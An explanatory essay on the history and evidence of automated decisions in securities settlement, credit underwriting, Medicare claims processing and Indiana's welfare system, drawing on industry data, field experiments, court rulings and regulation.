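DTCC does not break down its published fail rates by cause, so it is hard to tell how many fails automation could prevent. Automation may well have prevented an increase, since firms had one day less to make repairs and the rates barely changed. The shorter cycle brought the benefit regulators had sought, as NSCC's deposits fell from an average of $12.8 billion over the previous quarter to $9.1 billion, according to a DTCC statement in Markets Media's *T+1 Fail Rates Lower than May Average for T+2 Settlements* (2024).

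### Who still affirms late

The overall rate conceals large differences between the firms that affirm. In April 2026 the DTCC figures were:

| Who affirms | Share of eligible volume | Affirmed by 9 pm | Affirmed by midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime broker | 60% | 98% | 99% |
| Automatic, after a match | 11% | 97% | 97% |
| Custodian only | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| Custodian or investment manager | 19% | 87% | 89% |

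Custodians and managers who affirm their own trades handle 29 per cent of the volume but account for about three-quarters of the trades that miss the cut-off. In January 2024 they affirmed only 51 per cent by 9 pm, and they have improved a great deal since then. DTCC attributes the remaining gap to the many foreign firms in this group and to their not using automatic affirmation. The 9 pm cut-off in New York is 3 am in Frankfurt. A trade that misses the cut-off can still settle the next day, but the firms usually have to send separate delivery instructions.

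DTCC sells automatic affirmation, so it has a commercial reason to recommend affirmation, but in 2025 it proposed replacing it altogether. The United States is the only market that uses a confirmation followed by an affirmation. Currently, the parties may match a trade, affirm it and then authorise its delivery, which partly repeats the same check. Under the proposal, they would match and authorise the settlement details once, earlier in the process.

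The industry agreed with the idea in principle, and custodians were the most interested. But not all the other firms expected to benefit, they had other projects to pay for, and no regulator was forcing them to change. Affirmation rates were already high, and firms had spent years making a cumbersome process work, which weakened the case for a simpler one. DTCC dropped the proposal and will instead move the existing process from its mainframes to the cloud by the end of 2029.

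### Europe's move in October 2027

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland plan to move to T+1 together on 11 October 2027. They already match trades without the American affirmation step, but their task is harder in other ways. It involves 27 EU member states, more than 30 central depositories, several currencies and different legal systems, according to an article by the custodian bank BNY in PostTrade 360. The United States has one main depository for shares.

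With so many depositories, delivery instructions are more likely to conflict, and BNY calls problems with standing instructions a persistent cause of disruption. DTCC decided to require CTM users to name the depository for every trade, and it is due to start rejecting incomplete trades in September 2026. At the end of 2025, only 55 per cent of its clients named the depository every time.

Estimates of Europe's readiness for one-day settlement vary. DTCC's *We're Eighteen Months Out. Are We on Track for Europe T+1?* (2026) reported that firms matched 98 per cent of share trades on the same day in Europe's ten largest markets by volume, up from 92 per cent in 2024. The figure covers only trades on DTCC's own platform, whose users have already automated much of the work. Most firms polled at a DTCC webinar were still assessing what they needed to do. Surveys published in September 2025 and February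 2026 found about two-thirds of British and EU firms actively engaged, though some had only begun their assessments.

The new EU rule also excludes transactions in investment funds' own units, which may continue to settle more slowly. A fund could therefore have to pay for shares a day before its investors' money arrives. Industry testing is due to begin in early 2027, so firms still at the assessment stage in spring 2026 had less than a year to prepare their systems for it.

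## 1990s onward: loans approved without an underwriter

Unlike a settlement system, which compares two records of a trade that has already happened, a lender has to predict whether a stranger will repay, and may wait years to learn whether the prediction was right. Before credit scoring, an underwriter or credit manager made this prediction by judgement, after reading the application and often interviewing the applicant.

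Firms with many small customers wanted something faster. In the 1950s the mail-order company Spiegel's reportedly had teams of women score applicants by hand with punch cards and 42-pound calculators. The method that lasted came from Fair, Isaac & Company, and Poon (2007), in *Manufacturing scorecards, manufacturing scores*, traces it to the company's 1958 work for a small Louisiana finance company. The founders, William Fair and Earl Isaac, ran the business from a San Francisco flat and did their computing at night on machines lent by Standard Oil, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What Lenders See*. Their product was a cardboard scorecard, so the lender needed no computer of its own. Poon argues that American lenders came to use much the same method largely because the company sold it so persistently.

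### How a scorecard reaches a decision

To build a scorecard, an analyst takes a lender's old loans, separates the ones that borrowers repaid from the ones that went bad, and works out how strongly each fact on the application form predicted the result. Each answer then earns points. An invented scorecard for car loans might look like this:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Time at current address | Under two years: 10. Two years or more: 25 |
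| Housing | Rents: 15. Owns: 35 |
| Late payments in the past year | Two or more: 0. One: 30. None: 60 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 40%: 5. From 20 to 40%: 30. Under 20%: 50 |

A tenant who has lived at the same address for four years, has paid late once and spends 30 per cent of her income on debts gets 25 + 15 + 30 + 30 = 100 points.

The total represents the odds of repayment. Suppose that among past borrowers with 100 points, ten loans were repaid for every one that went bad, and that the odds double with every 20 extra points. The default rate is then about 9 per cent at 100 points and 5 per cent at 120. If the lender earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $10,000 on a bad one, it breaks even at 100 points and could set its cut-off there.

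Many lenders use two cut-offs instead. This lender might approve everyone with 120 points or more, decline everyone below 90 and refer the rest to an underwriter. Close to the break-even point, a payslip or a phone call could easily change the answer, so it is worth paying someone to review the application. The tenant with 100 points would go into the exception queue, while the approvals above that range and the refusals below it would be fully delegated decisions.

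Knock-out rules override the score. If the lender refuses anyone with an open bankruptcy, a bankrupt homeowner with the maximum 170 points is still refused. Other checks flag bad data, such as a Social Security number that does not match the address.

American car lenders work in roughly this way today. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, explains that the credit analyst who receives a referred application does not see everything behind the computer's output and judges the case afresh under the lender's guidelines. The analyst can ask for a co-signer, a larger down payment or a cheaper car. The analyst may also notice that a low score comes from an old bankruptcy, which stays on a credit report for seven to ten years, and that the applicant's finances have since recovered.

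In 1991 Fair, Isaac made its general-purpose scores available at all three major American credit bureaus, according to St. Ignatius College Preparatory's *Founder of FICO, William Fair ’39 brought data analysis to credit scores*. A lender without thousands of old loans of its own to analyse could now buy a score. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, introduced automated mortgage underwriting systems called Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector. According to Khoei, the result is either "Accept", which means the loan meets the requirements for purchase, or "Caution", which means a person has to underwrite it by hand. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, later introduced a scorecard that returns "Accept" or "Refer".

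None of those answers is a refusal, but a car lender's system refuses people automatically, and an analyst may never see the application of someone it wrongly turns down.

### What scoring changed at one car lender

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) examines a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. The average applicant's household earned about $28,000 a year, and almost a third of applicants had no bank account. Until 2001, staff at the dealership asked about income and debts but formally recorded little of what they heard. The company did not check credit bureau records, and for most of that time it required the same $600 minimum down payment from everyone.

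At the end of June 2001 the company started scoring applicants. Staff still made the sale, but the score now determined which cars an applicant could choose from and the minimum down payment, which rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants. Interest rates hardly varied with the score, since most were already at or near the legal maximum.

Profit rose by roughly $1,000 a loan, on an average loan of about $9,000. Among high-risk applicants, the gain came from making fewer and better loans. Almost one in four of them bought a car before the company introduced scoring, and fewer than half as many did afterwards. Earlier research on the same company had found that buyers who can only just afford the minimum down payment are much more likely to default, and a higher minimum kept many of them out. The default rate among high-risk buyers fell from 70 to 62 per cent.

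However, some of the sales the company now lost had been profitable. Profit per high-risk *applicant* fell slightly. It rose, by about $105, only if roughly $1,000 per loan is deducted for selling, handling and collection.

The company used scoring to identify customers who were likely to keep paying. These low-risk customers bought cars about as often as before and defaulted about as often, but the company lent them more, so they bought better cars. The better cars cost the company $431 more on average, and it charged $1,125 more for them. A good part of the gain therefore came from a higher markup, which the buyers financed at close to 30 per cent interest.

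The study compared one year with another, so something else could have changed in between. The company had 12 per cent fewer applicants in the second year, and unemployment was higher. But Einav and colleagues found somewhat larger gains per loan when they allowed for local economic conditions, and nearly every dealership showed the same pattern. Coincidence would not easily explain why down payments rose for one group and loans grew for the other.

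### Two million applications assigned at random

In 2013 another American car lender started an experiment that avoids this problem. The company buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships, competing with other lenders for each one. It introduced a system that could fully replace its underwriters, but kept the underwriters and randomly assigned each application to the system or an underwriter with equal probability. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, report that about 2 million applications were assigned this way and that about 140,000 of them became loans.

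Underwriters and the computer used similar facts about borrowers. Underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The computer put the borrower's details into an equation that predicted the risk of default, as the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues explains.

*Rise of the Machines* (2024), which appeared in a 2025 issue of *Management Science*, reports that automated underwriting produced 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates than human underwriting. Both figures are relative. Underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 per cent of the money invested, and the computer's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The computer's loans also had a default rate 1.6 points lower and interest rates 0.44 points higher.

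About two-fifths of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated their future payments. These estimates do not seem to matter much to the result, since the computer's advantage was 2.5 points among almost 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

The advantage varied a great deal between types of loan, according to the 2021 results:

| Loans | Computer's profit advantage, in percentage points |
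|---|---|
| All | 2.7 |
| Lowest quarter by credit score | 4.1 |
| Highest quarter by credit score | 1.9 |
| Lowest quarter by debt relative to income | 1.3 |
| Highest quarter by debt relative to income | 3.6 |
| Just below a limit of 125% of the car's value | 7.5 |

Jansen and colleagues also sorted the loans by complexity, defined as the expected error in predicting whether a loan will default. On simple, low-risk loans, the underwriters and the computer did about equally well. As loans became more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse while the computer's stayed fairly stable. This runs against the usual argument for keeping underwriters, that they are most useful in difficult cases.

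The last row of the table has more to do with how underwriters were paid. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, reports that they received an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay linked to how their loans performed. If a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125 per cent of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate, which made the lender's bid less attractive to the dealer. A loan just under the limit was easier to win, and the underwriters' loans bunched there. These loans went to people with weaker credit scores and more past bankruptcies than the computer's loans at the same point, and carried lower interest rates.

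After one year, the underwriters' loans at the limit were defaulting no more often than the computer's, but after three years their default rate was 8 percentage points higher. An underwriter could collect commissions for well over a year before the losses showed, so bad lending decisions can be slow to detect whether a person or a machine makes them.

Indarte questions whether complexity and pay are separate explanations. Complex loans may simply be easier to manipulate, so the underwriters' poor results on them could be more evidence of bad incentives. She suggests checking whether complex loans bunch more heavily under the limit. She also wants data on the rejected applicants, because without that data outsiders cannot check that the lottery gave both sides the same mix of people.

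Her other objections are that the result may not apply beyond the one lender and one product studied. In small-business lending, an underwriter may know things about the borrower that no form records. People may also be less willing to walk away from a car loan than from a mortgage, because they need the car to get to work. And if every lender adopted the same technology, competition might eliminate the extra profit.

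Lenders can also raise profit without judging risk better. Morse (2024) notes in *AI Innovation for Credit* that profits rose by more than defaults fell, and warns that lenders could use algorithms to identify people who are unlikely to shop around and charge them more. Nothing in the experiment shows that this lender did so, but its computer charged about 0.3 points more even after the researchers allowed for differences between borrowers, cars and loans.

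The result is also hard to read as a contest between people and machines. The underwriters had to use crude tiers, and their commission gave them a reason to game them, while the computer used a proper equation. The lender might have recovered some of the lost profit by changing the underwriters' guidelines and pay.

### Letting staff change the answer

Several studies have examined people working with a score instead of competing against it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, gave half the lenders on a credit-scoring platform a slider to adjust the computer's score. Jansen and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the lenders improved incrementally on the machine's recommendations. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to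 question an AI's recommendations.

What staff know and how their employer pays them also seem to matter here. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a small-business lender that lets loan officers override its model. Officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, such as the borrower's family support or business prospects, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The researchers could not observe what the model's own terms would have earned, so they assumed that a borrower who defaulted would have defaulted under those terms too. Liu (2026), discussing the paper, objects that this assumption hides the worst use of discretion, where an officer approves a larger loan and the extra debt causes the default.

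A credit score may change little if loan officers receive it only as advice. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, loan officers had been treating local borrowers differently from those from elsewhere. The difference shrank substantially when an algorithm made the initial decision and officers could adjust it, which they did only modestly. The researchers found no reduction in bias when officers were only shown a credit score.

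### When conditions change

The car-loan experiment took place in ordinary economic times. An equation fitted to old loans is reliable only if new borrowers behave like old ones, and lenders had already seen cases where they did not. In 2008 WardsAuto reported that some American car lenders had switched off automatic approvals after heavy losses. At Citizens Auto Finance, staff were again making 99 per cent of approval decisions. The economy was part of the trouble, but applicants were also overstating their income, which the software could not detect. An executive at the bank BB&T described customers who were turned down a couple of times and then gave a different income figure.

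The same lenders still let computers refuse people. A mistaken approval eventually appears in the accounts as a loss, but a lender that wrongly refuses someone loses a customer and never hears from them again. Losses alone would therefore have given lenders little reason to re-examine the refusals.

Khoei used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether human underwriters protect a lender when its model goes out of date. This happens when the world changes but the software still works as its designers intended. It is a different problem from a coding fault, such as the one that led Wells Fargo to refuse mortgage relief to customers who qualified for it.

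Her data cover American loans for new cars made between 2018 and 2022, and they record whether a person or a computer approved each one. Lenders do not normally assign applications at random, so she looked for cases where similar people were treated differently, and found them at Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies. At Nissan, for example, the share of loans approved by computer jumped by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. Someone with a score of 721 is much like someone with 719, but is more likely to get an automated decision. She estimated the effect of automation itself by comparing loans on either side of such thresholds, before and after the pandemic began.

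For loans made before the pandemic, the probability of default within three years did not differ significantly between automated and manual underwriting. For loans made after it began, automation raised that probability by an estimated 14.3 percentage points.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7 per cent of all the loans near these thresholds defaulted within three years. The 14.3-point estimate applies to the small group of borrowers whose treatment depended on which side of the threshold they fell, and it comes from scaling up a much smaller difference. In the pandemic period, crossing a threshold raised the chance of an automated decision by about 5.5 points after controlling for other factors. An effect of 14.3 points on those loans would therefore appear as a difference of only about 0.8 points between everyone just above the threshold and everyone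 just below.

Khoei's second comparison is less precise but much broader. She compared lenders that relied almost entirely on automation with lenders that also used underwriters. After the pandemic began, three-year default rates at the automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the others. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. However, the automated lenders' customers already had better credit scores and had been paying much lower interest rates, so the pandemic could have affected the two groups differently for reasons other than automation.

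The loan terms suggest how underwriters may have helped. After the pandemic began, automated loans near the thresholds were larger and ran for longer than manual ones. Khoei thinks underwriters became more cautious because they realised government relief was inflating credit scores and certain industries were about to lay people off. This is plausible, but her data on what the underwriters approved don't include their reasons.

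The mixed lenders moved only 2.6 per cent of their loans from computers to people. Their underwriters were already busy, and new ones take time to train. A lender that wants people to take over when a model fails must therefore employ them before it fails. The gap in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with data from the pandemic, which they could get only after borrowers had had time to default.

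The two sets of findings are fairly consistent. In normal times, people and computers performed similarly at the high credit scores where Khoei could compare them most closely, much as Jansen and colleagues found for simple loans. Automation gained most with riskier borrowers in the experiment, but fully automated lenders also did worst with such borrowers in the pandemic. A lender choosing between human and automated underwriting has to weigh a modest gain in most years against a larger loss in a rare bad one, and neither study can show how rare the bad years will be.

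### Reasons for refusal and the right to a person

American law lets a computer refuse a loan but requires the lender to explain why. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

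The regulation's official commentary suggests a way to extract reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each question with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant on the invented scorecard gets 60 points:

| Question | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Late payments | 30 | 45 | 15 |
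| Time at address | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Housing | 15 | 20 | 5 |

The letter would list her debts first and her late payment second. If a knock-out rule caused the refusal, the lender must instead name the factor that rule tests. The letter can help her spot a wrong figure for her debts, but not discover that the scorecard gives debts too much weight, because she sees only her own case.

Fair-lending law also limits what a score may use. Morse explains that, under the case law, a lender whose method disadvantages a protected group must show a business necessity, and that courts accept predicting credit risk as one but not predicting profit. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing this test of unequal effects from Regulation B. The proposal would not change the duty to give reasons.

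Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

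In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Credit bureaus had argued that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only supplied a number. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her, and SCHUFA replied that the lender made the decision. Without this ruling, the bureau could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could say that it did not know how the score worked. The ruling also means that adding an employee who routinely approves whatever the score implies does not take the process outside Article 22.

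In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain, after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data. The company could not meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula, but it might by telling her how different data would have changed the result.

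The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that allows most significant automated decisions as long as the safeguards are in place, and keeps the stricter rule mainly for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The EU has, however, strengthened protections for consumer borrowers. Its revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles them to ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay.

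## 1990s onward: insurance claims paid by rule

A health insurer usually receives a medical bill after the treatment has happened. It has to establish what the doctor did, whether the policy covers it and what the price is, but it does not have to predict anything. A computer can look all of this up if the bill arrives in a form it can read.

### Turning treatment into codes

American claims therefore describe treatment in codes. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, lists the main sets. Diagnosis codes come from an international classification that the World Health Organization first developed. The American Medical Association owns the codes for most of what doctors do, and government agencies maintain others. Another 382 two-character codes, called modifiers, add details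 such as which side of the body the doctor treated. Without these, the same procedure on both knees on one day would look like one bill sent twice.

The codes also need a common layout. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, set up a process for insurers, providers and others to agree on standard formats for electronic transactions, including claims. All American insurers now use the same basic claim format, though people in the trade still call the electronic versions by the names of the old paper forms. As with CUSIP numbers for securities, the benefit depends on everyone using the same standard, which lets a doctor's office bill dozens of insurers from one program.

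Many offices send their claims through a clearinghouse, a private firm that checks that each claim is complete and correctly formatted before passing it on. CAQH (2025), an industry body that surveys insurers and providers, found that 98 per cent of medical claims were sent fully electronically, compared with only 24 per cent of attachments, the documents that support a claim. The supporting evidence therefore usually reaches the insurer more slowly than the claim's codes.

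### One claim from bill to payment

Suppose a doctor bills $240 for an office visit. The insurer's system first matches the patient to a member and the doctor to a known provider, and checks that the policy was in force on the day of the visit. If the member number is wrong, the system rejects the claim and returns it to the doctor for correction. A rejection differs from a denial, which is a decision not to pay.

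The system then looks for duplicates by comparing the patient, doctor, date, procedure and amount with those in earlier claims. In Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, the software automatically refuses exact copies. Near matches undergo further tests or go to a member of staff. A claim that corrects an earlier one carries a code so that the software replaces the old claim.

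Coding edits come next. Some catch impossible quantities, such as a bill for trimming 13 toenails. Others catch items that a doctor may not bill together, such as a heart rhythm strip and the full electrocardiogram that already includes it. The system then applies the insurer's coverage rules, which may allow payment for a procedure only with certain diagnoses. These rules also produce the automated denials on grounds of medical necessity that later became the subject of lawsuits and new laws.

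If the claim passes, the system looks up the price and divides it between the patient and the plan. In this case the price, called the allowed amount, is $150. The patient first pays the $40 left on her deductible, which is the sum she must pay each year before the plan contributes. She then pays 20 per cent of the remaining $110 as coinsurance.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed amount | From the insurer's price list | $150 |
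| Remaining deductible | The patient pays this first | $40 |
| Coinsurance | 20% of the other $110 | $22 |
| Patient owes | $40 + $22 | $62 |
| Plan pays | $150 − $62 | $88 |

If the doctor has a contract with the plan, he gives up the other $90 of his bill.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose the program calculates the patient's 20 per cent share on the full $150, before subtracting the $40 deductible. The patient then owes $30 + $40 = $70, which is $8 too much. Few patients would check the sum or complain about $8, but the same mistake on 100,000 similar claims would cost patients $800,000. A wrong entry in a patient's record can cost one person more. If she had already met her deductible but her record did not show it, she would pay $62 instead of $30.

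At the end, the system pays the claim, denies it or holds it for a person.

### Medicare pays first

Medicare is the largest example of this process. Its traditional programme, which is separate from the private plans Medicare also funds, pays providers for each service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, hires private companies to process the claims. In fiscal year 2023, these companies handled more than 1.1 billion claims and paid out $431.5 billion. That is about three million claims a day, averaging roughly $380 each.

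By law, Medicare's contractors must pay a "clean" claim within 30 days or owe the provider interest. A clean claim complies with Medicare's rules and needs no further investigation. To find out which claims are clean, the contractors screen doctors', outpatient and equipment claims against more than 4.5 million coding edits, which CMS updates every quarter. They can also add their own edits and write coverage rules for their regions.

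MedPAC says that only a small number of claims undergo manual review. CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) covers 24,974 lines that auditors examined from claims by doctors, laboratories and similar providers. The contractors had recorded an automated review for 6,044 of these lines, a "routine" or "complex" review for 30, and no review for the other 18,900. If "routine" and "complex" mean that a person looked, people reviewed about one line in 800. For medical equipment, it was 136 lines out of 19,347, or about one in 140. The auditors deliberately examine more of some services than others, so these proportions do not apply exactly to all claims.

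In 2024 the contractors initially denied 10 per cent of claims under Part B, which covers doctors' services and many others outside hospital stays. They had processed about 950 million such claims in fiscal 2023, so that rate implies roughly 95 million denials a year. Because so few claims are reviewed manually, software must have made most of these denials with no person involved. Providers and patients can appeal through up to five levels.

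Contractors review some claims after payment and try to recover money they should not have paid. The trade calls this "pay and chase".

### Estimating the errors from a sample

CMS has reviewers check a sample of claims to learn how often Medicare pays wrongly. Its manual chapter *The Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Program* (2026) describes a stratified random sample, which divides the claims into groups and draws from each at random. The reviewers request the medical records behind each claim and decide whether the contractor paid or denied it properly.

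For fiscal 2025, the estimated improper-payment rate was 6.55 per cent, or $28.8 billion. The claims dated from July 2023 to June 2024.

| Who billed | Claims reviewed | Total paid | Improper rate | Improper payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, nursing homes and other institutions | 17,401 | $316.4bn | 5.4% | $16.9bn |
| Doctors, laboratories and similar providers | 11,600 | $114.1bn | 8.4% | $9.6bn |
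| Suppliers of medical equipment | 8,650 | $9.4bn | 24.1% | $2.3bn |
| All | 37,651 | $439.9bn | 6.55% | $28.8bn |

Equipment suppliers received about 2 per cent of the money but accounted for 23 per cent of the claims reviewed. Without this oversampling, the sample would include too few supplier claims to give a useful rate. The national estimate corrects for it by weighting each group's rate by what Medicare spent on that group. A simple average of the three rates would be 12.6 per cent, almost double the weighted estimate.

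An improper payment is one that does not meet the programme's requirements, usually because the provider's records are missing or insufficient. Insufficient records accounted for 53 per cent of the improper money and missing records for 12 per cent. Care that reviewers judged medically unnecessary accounted for 15 per cent, and wrong codes for 11 per cent. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) states that the rate "is not a measure of fraud". The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, uses the term "unknown payment" when the documents are insufficient to show whether a payment was correct.

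In 30 of the sampled claims for hip and knee replacements, for example, the X-rays that should have justified the surgery were missing from the file. The patients presumably received their new joints, and many probably needed them. In 119 others, the reviewers found that the patient did not need to be admitted and the hospital should have billed for an outpatient operation. Medicare would still have owed something for those, so CMS lowers the national rate by 0.2 percentage points to allow for hospitals billing again at the outpatient price.

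The rate also depends on how strict the reviewers are. It was 3.6 per cent in 2008 and 12.4 per cent in 2009. Doctors and hospitals can hardly have become three times worse at billing in a year, so stricter reviewing is more likely. Almost all of the increase was in insufficient documents and unnecessary care, the two categories that depend most on a reviewer's judgement.

Fraud can also pass the review, because a dishonest provider may send a complete set of false records. CMS warns that undetected fraud may remain among the payments it counts as correct. MedPAC describes a rheumatologist in Alaska who bought 369 units of medication and billed for 4,829. His claims could have been consistent with one another, and a claim does not include the purchase records that would have exposed him. Unlike a share trade, a Medicare claim has no second record to match it against, since the provider supplies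 nearly all the information.

### What a sample can miss

The sample gives a reasonably precise national rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.9 to 7.2 per cent, but estimates for smaller groups are much less precise. In Virginia, reviewers checked 261 equipment claims and estimated that 73 per cent of the money was improper, with an interval of 37 to 109 per cent.

It is also a poor way to find a particular faulty edit. Reviewers check roughly one claim in 30,000. If a new edit wrongly paid 10,000 claims before someone fixed it, an evenly spread sample would have only a 28 per cent chance of including any of them. A reviewer who did find one would see a single wrong payment, with nothing to show that 9,999 others had the same cause. The results are also slow to appear. It took the health department until January 2026 to publish the national rate that covered claims from July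 2023.

Medicare's recovery auditors, who keep a share of the improper payments they recover, identified $227.8 million in savings in fiscal 2024. That is less than 1 per cent of the estimated improper payments, although other contractors also pursue repayment, and providers may still produce some of the missing documents.

CMS has therefore tried to catch more improper claims before it pays them. Since 2011 its Fraud Prevention System has searched claims for suspicious billing patterns and passed leads to investigators. The agency recently began running the system on some claims before payment. For certain services, providers must now ask for approval first. CMS also has people review the claims of newly enrolled hospices in six states. By June 2025 it had reviewed 668 hospices this way and expelled 122 of them from Medicare. *CMS, Education tout data-driven fraud prevention savings* (Federal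 News Network, November 2026) reported that the agency was promoting such prevention as an alternative to pay and chase.

When software pays almost every claim that looks correct, it matters a great deal who is allowed to submit claims. In November 2026, *Medicare*, a report by the government's audit office (GAO), found that equipment suppliers could potentially get round the checks that CMS makes when they enrol. These suppliers already have by far the highest improper-payment rate of the three groups.

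### Small claims for stolen phones and late flights

Property and travel insurers find it harder to check claims automatically because the customer who reports a loss, such as a stolen phone, also receives the money. To pay such claims within seconds, an insurer has to limit automatic handling to small amounts and simple types of loss, and send everything else to an adjuster.

The limit on the amount follows from the cost of checking. Suppose an adjuster's investigation costs $80 and 4 per cent of phone claims are false. If the adjuster catches every false claim, investigating a $500 claim saves $20 on average, so the insurer does better to pay at once. Investigation breaks even at $2,000. But customers may learn where the limit is. If the share of false claims below it rises to 20 per cent, the break-even point drops to $400, and the insurer does better to investigate a $500 claim.

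Some claims are easier to pay by rule because the loss leaves an independent record. A travel policy might pay a fixed sum when a flight arrives more than three hours late. The insurer can check the arrival time against flight data and does not have to value the loss. A claim for a leaking pipe is harder to pay by rule because the repair cost depends on what a builder finds behind the wall.

Similar arithmetic applies to Medicare. With an average claim of about $380 and an improper rate of 6.55 per cent, checking every claim perfectly would save about $25 per claim. Obtaining and reading a medical record probably costs more than that, and most improper claims would turn out only to be missing a document. It makes sense to have people review only expensive or suspicious claims, even though that leaves many errors among the cheap ones.

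### When the clearinghouse stopped

Automatic adjudication works only if claims can reach the insurer's computer. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a large American clearinghouse and payment company, with ransomware, which locks an organisation's systems until the organisation pays. The attack disrupted claims and payments across the country, and many claims could not reach insurers even though the insurers' adjudication rules were unaffected. It also affected the data of about 193 million people, making it the largest health data breach in American history.

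According to CAQH, providers and insurers sent transactions through other clearinghouses and insurers' web portals, and staff sometimes submitted claims by hand. Staff also had to exchange supporting documents manually for appeals and prior approvals. Once electronic connections were working again, insurers often handled the backlog with bundled or advance payments. A Reuters headline that CAQH cites put the backlog of medical claims at $14 billion. An advance keeps a clinic open, but someone must still adjudicate the claims later and settle the difference.

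CAQH, which promotes automation, presents the attack as proof that the industry could adapt. In its surveys before and after the attack, 98 per cent of claims were fully electronic, but an annual figure can easily mask several weeks of disruption. The proportion of attachments sent electronically fell from 32 to 24 per cent, so part of the system had not returned to its earlier level of automation.

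Manual work could not have replaced the lost connections for long. An office that normally sends 2 per cent of its claims by hand would see its manual workload grow fifty-fold if it had to send all of them that way. Manual work also costs more, averaging between $7 and just over $8 per transaction for medical providers over the three most recent surveys, against roughly $3 electronically. CAQH does not measure how many staff could still process claims manually, but no office would keep fifty times as many as it normally needs. Most claims probably kept moving through a second electronic route, and providers that had already set one up were in a much better position than those that had to arrange one during the outage.

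## 2006 to 2019: automated refusals and fraud findings in public benefits

A doctor whose claim comes back unpaid usually has office staff who can correct and resubmit it. People who apply for food stamps or Medicaid have to correct mistakes themselves, and may go without food or medicine until they do. In Indiana, each household on benefits once had its own state caseworker to ask for help.

### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

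In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels signed a ten-year contract with IBM to modernise Indiana's welfare system, for $1.3 billion according to Case Clips' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016). Under the new process, which started in 2007, people applied by telephone, fax or internet, and the Indianapolis Business Journal reports that they lost their assigned caseworkers. Whoever answered the phone at the call centre was unlikely to know their case.

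Applicants had to prove their eligibility with as many as 20 to 30 documents, including bank statements, identity cards and utility bills. The ACLU, a civil liberties group whose Indiana branch sued the state, says the agency rejected an application if a single document was missing. The agency's rejection letter told applicants they had "failed to cooperate".

Indiana's new process lost documents, and under a rule like this an office refuses many people even if it rarely loses anything. Suppose an applicant sends 25 documents and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost. The chance that all 25 arrive is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 per cent, so the office would refuse about 22 per cent of the people who had sent everything.

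Medicare pays a hospital first and looks for missing documents later. In Indiana the applicant got nothing.

Sheila Perdue, a disabled woman, thought she had given the agency everything it asked for. Months later she received a notice that her benefits would end because of a "failure to cooperate". Her lawyers at the ACLU of Indiana, who sued on her behalf in 2008, say tens of thousands of people with severe disabilities were told the same. Their figure does not separate people who qualified from people who did not, but refusals on this ground had clearly become routine.

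In 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the denial notices explained too little (Case Clips, *Perdue v. Gargano*, 2012). An applicant who believes she has cooperated cannot fix the problem unless the notice names the missing document. But the court held that the state could refuse food stamps to applicants who failed to cooperate.

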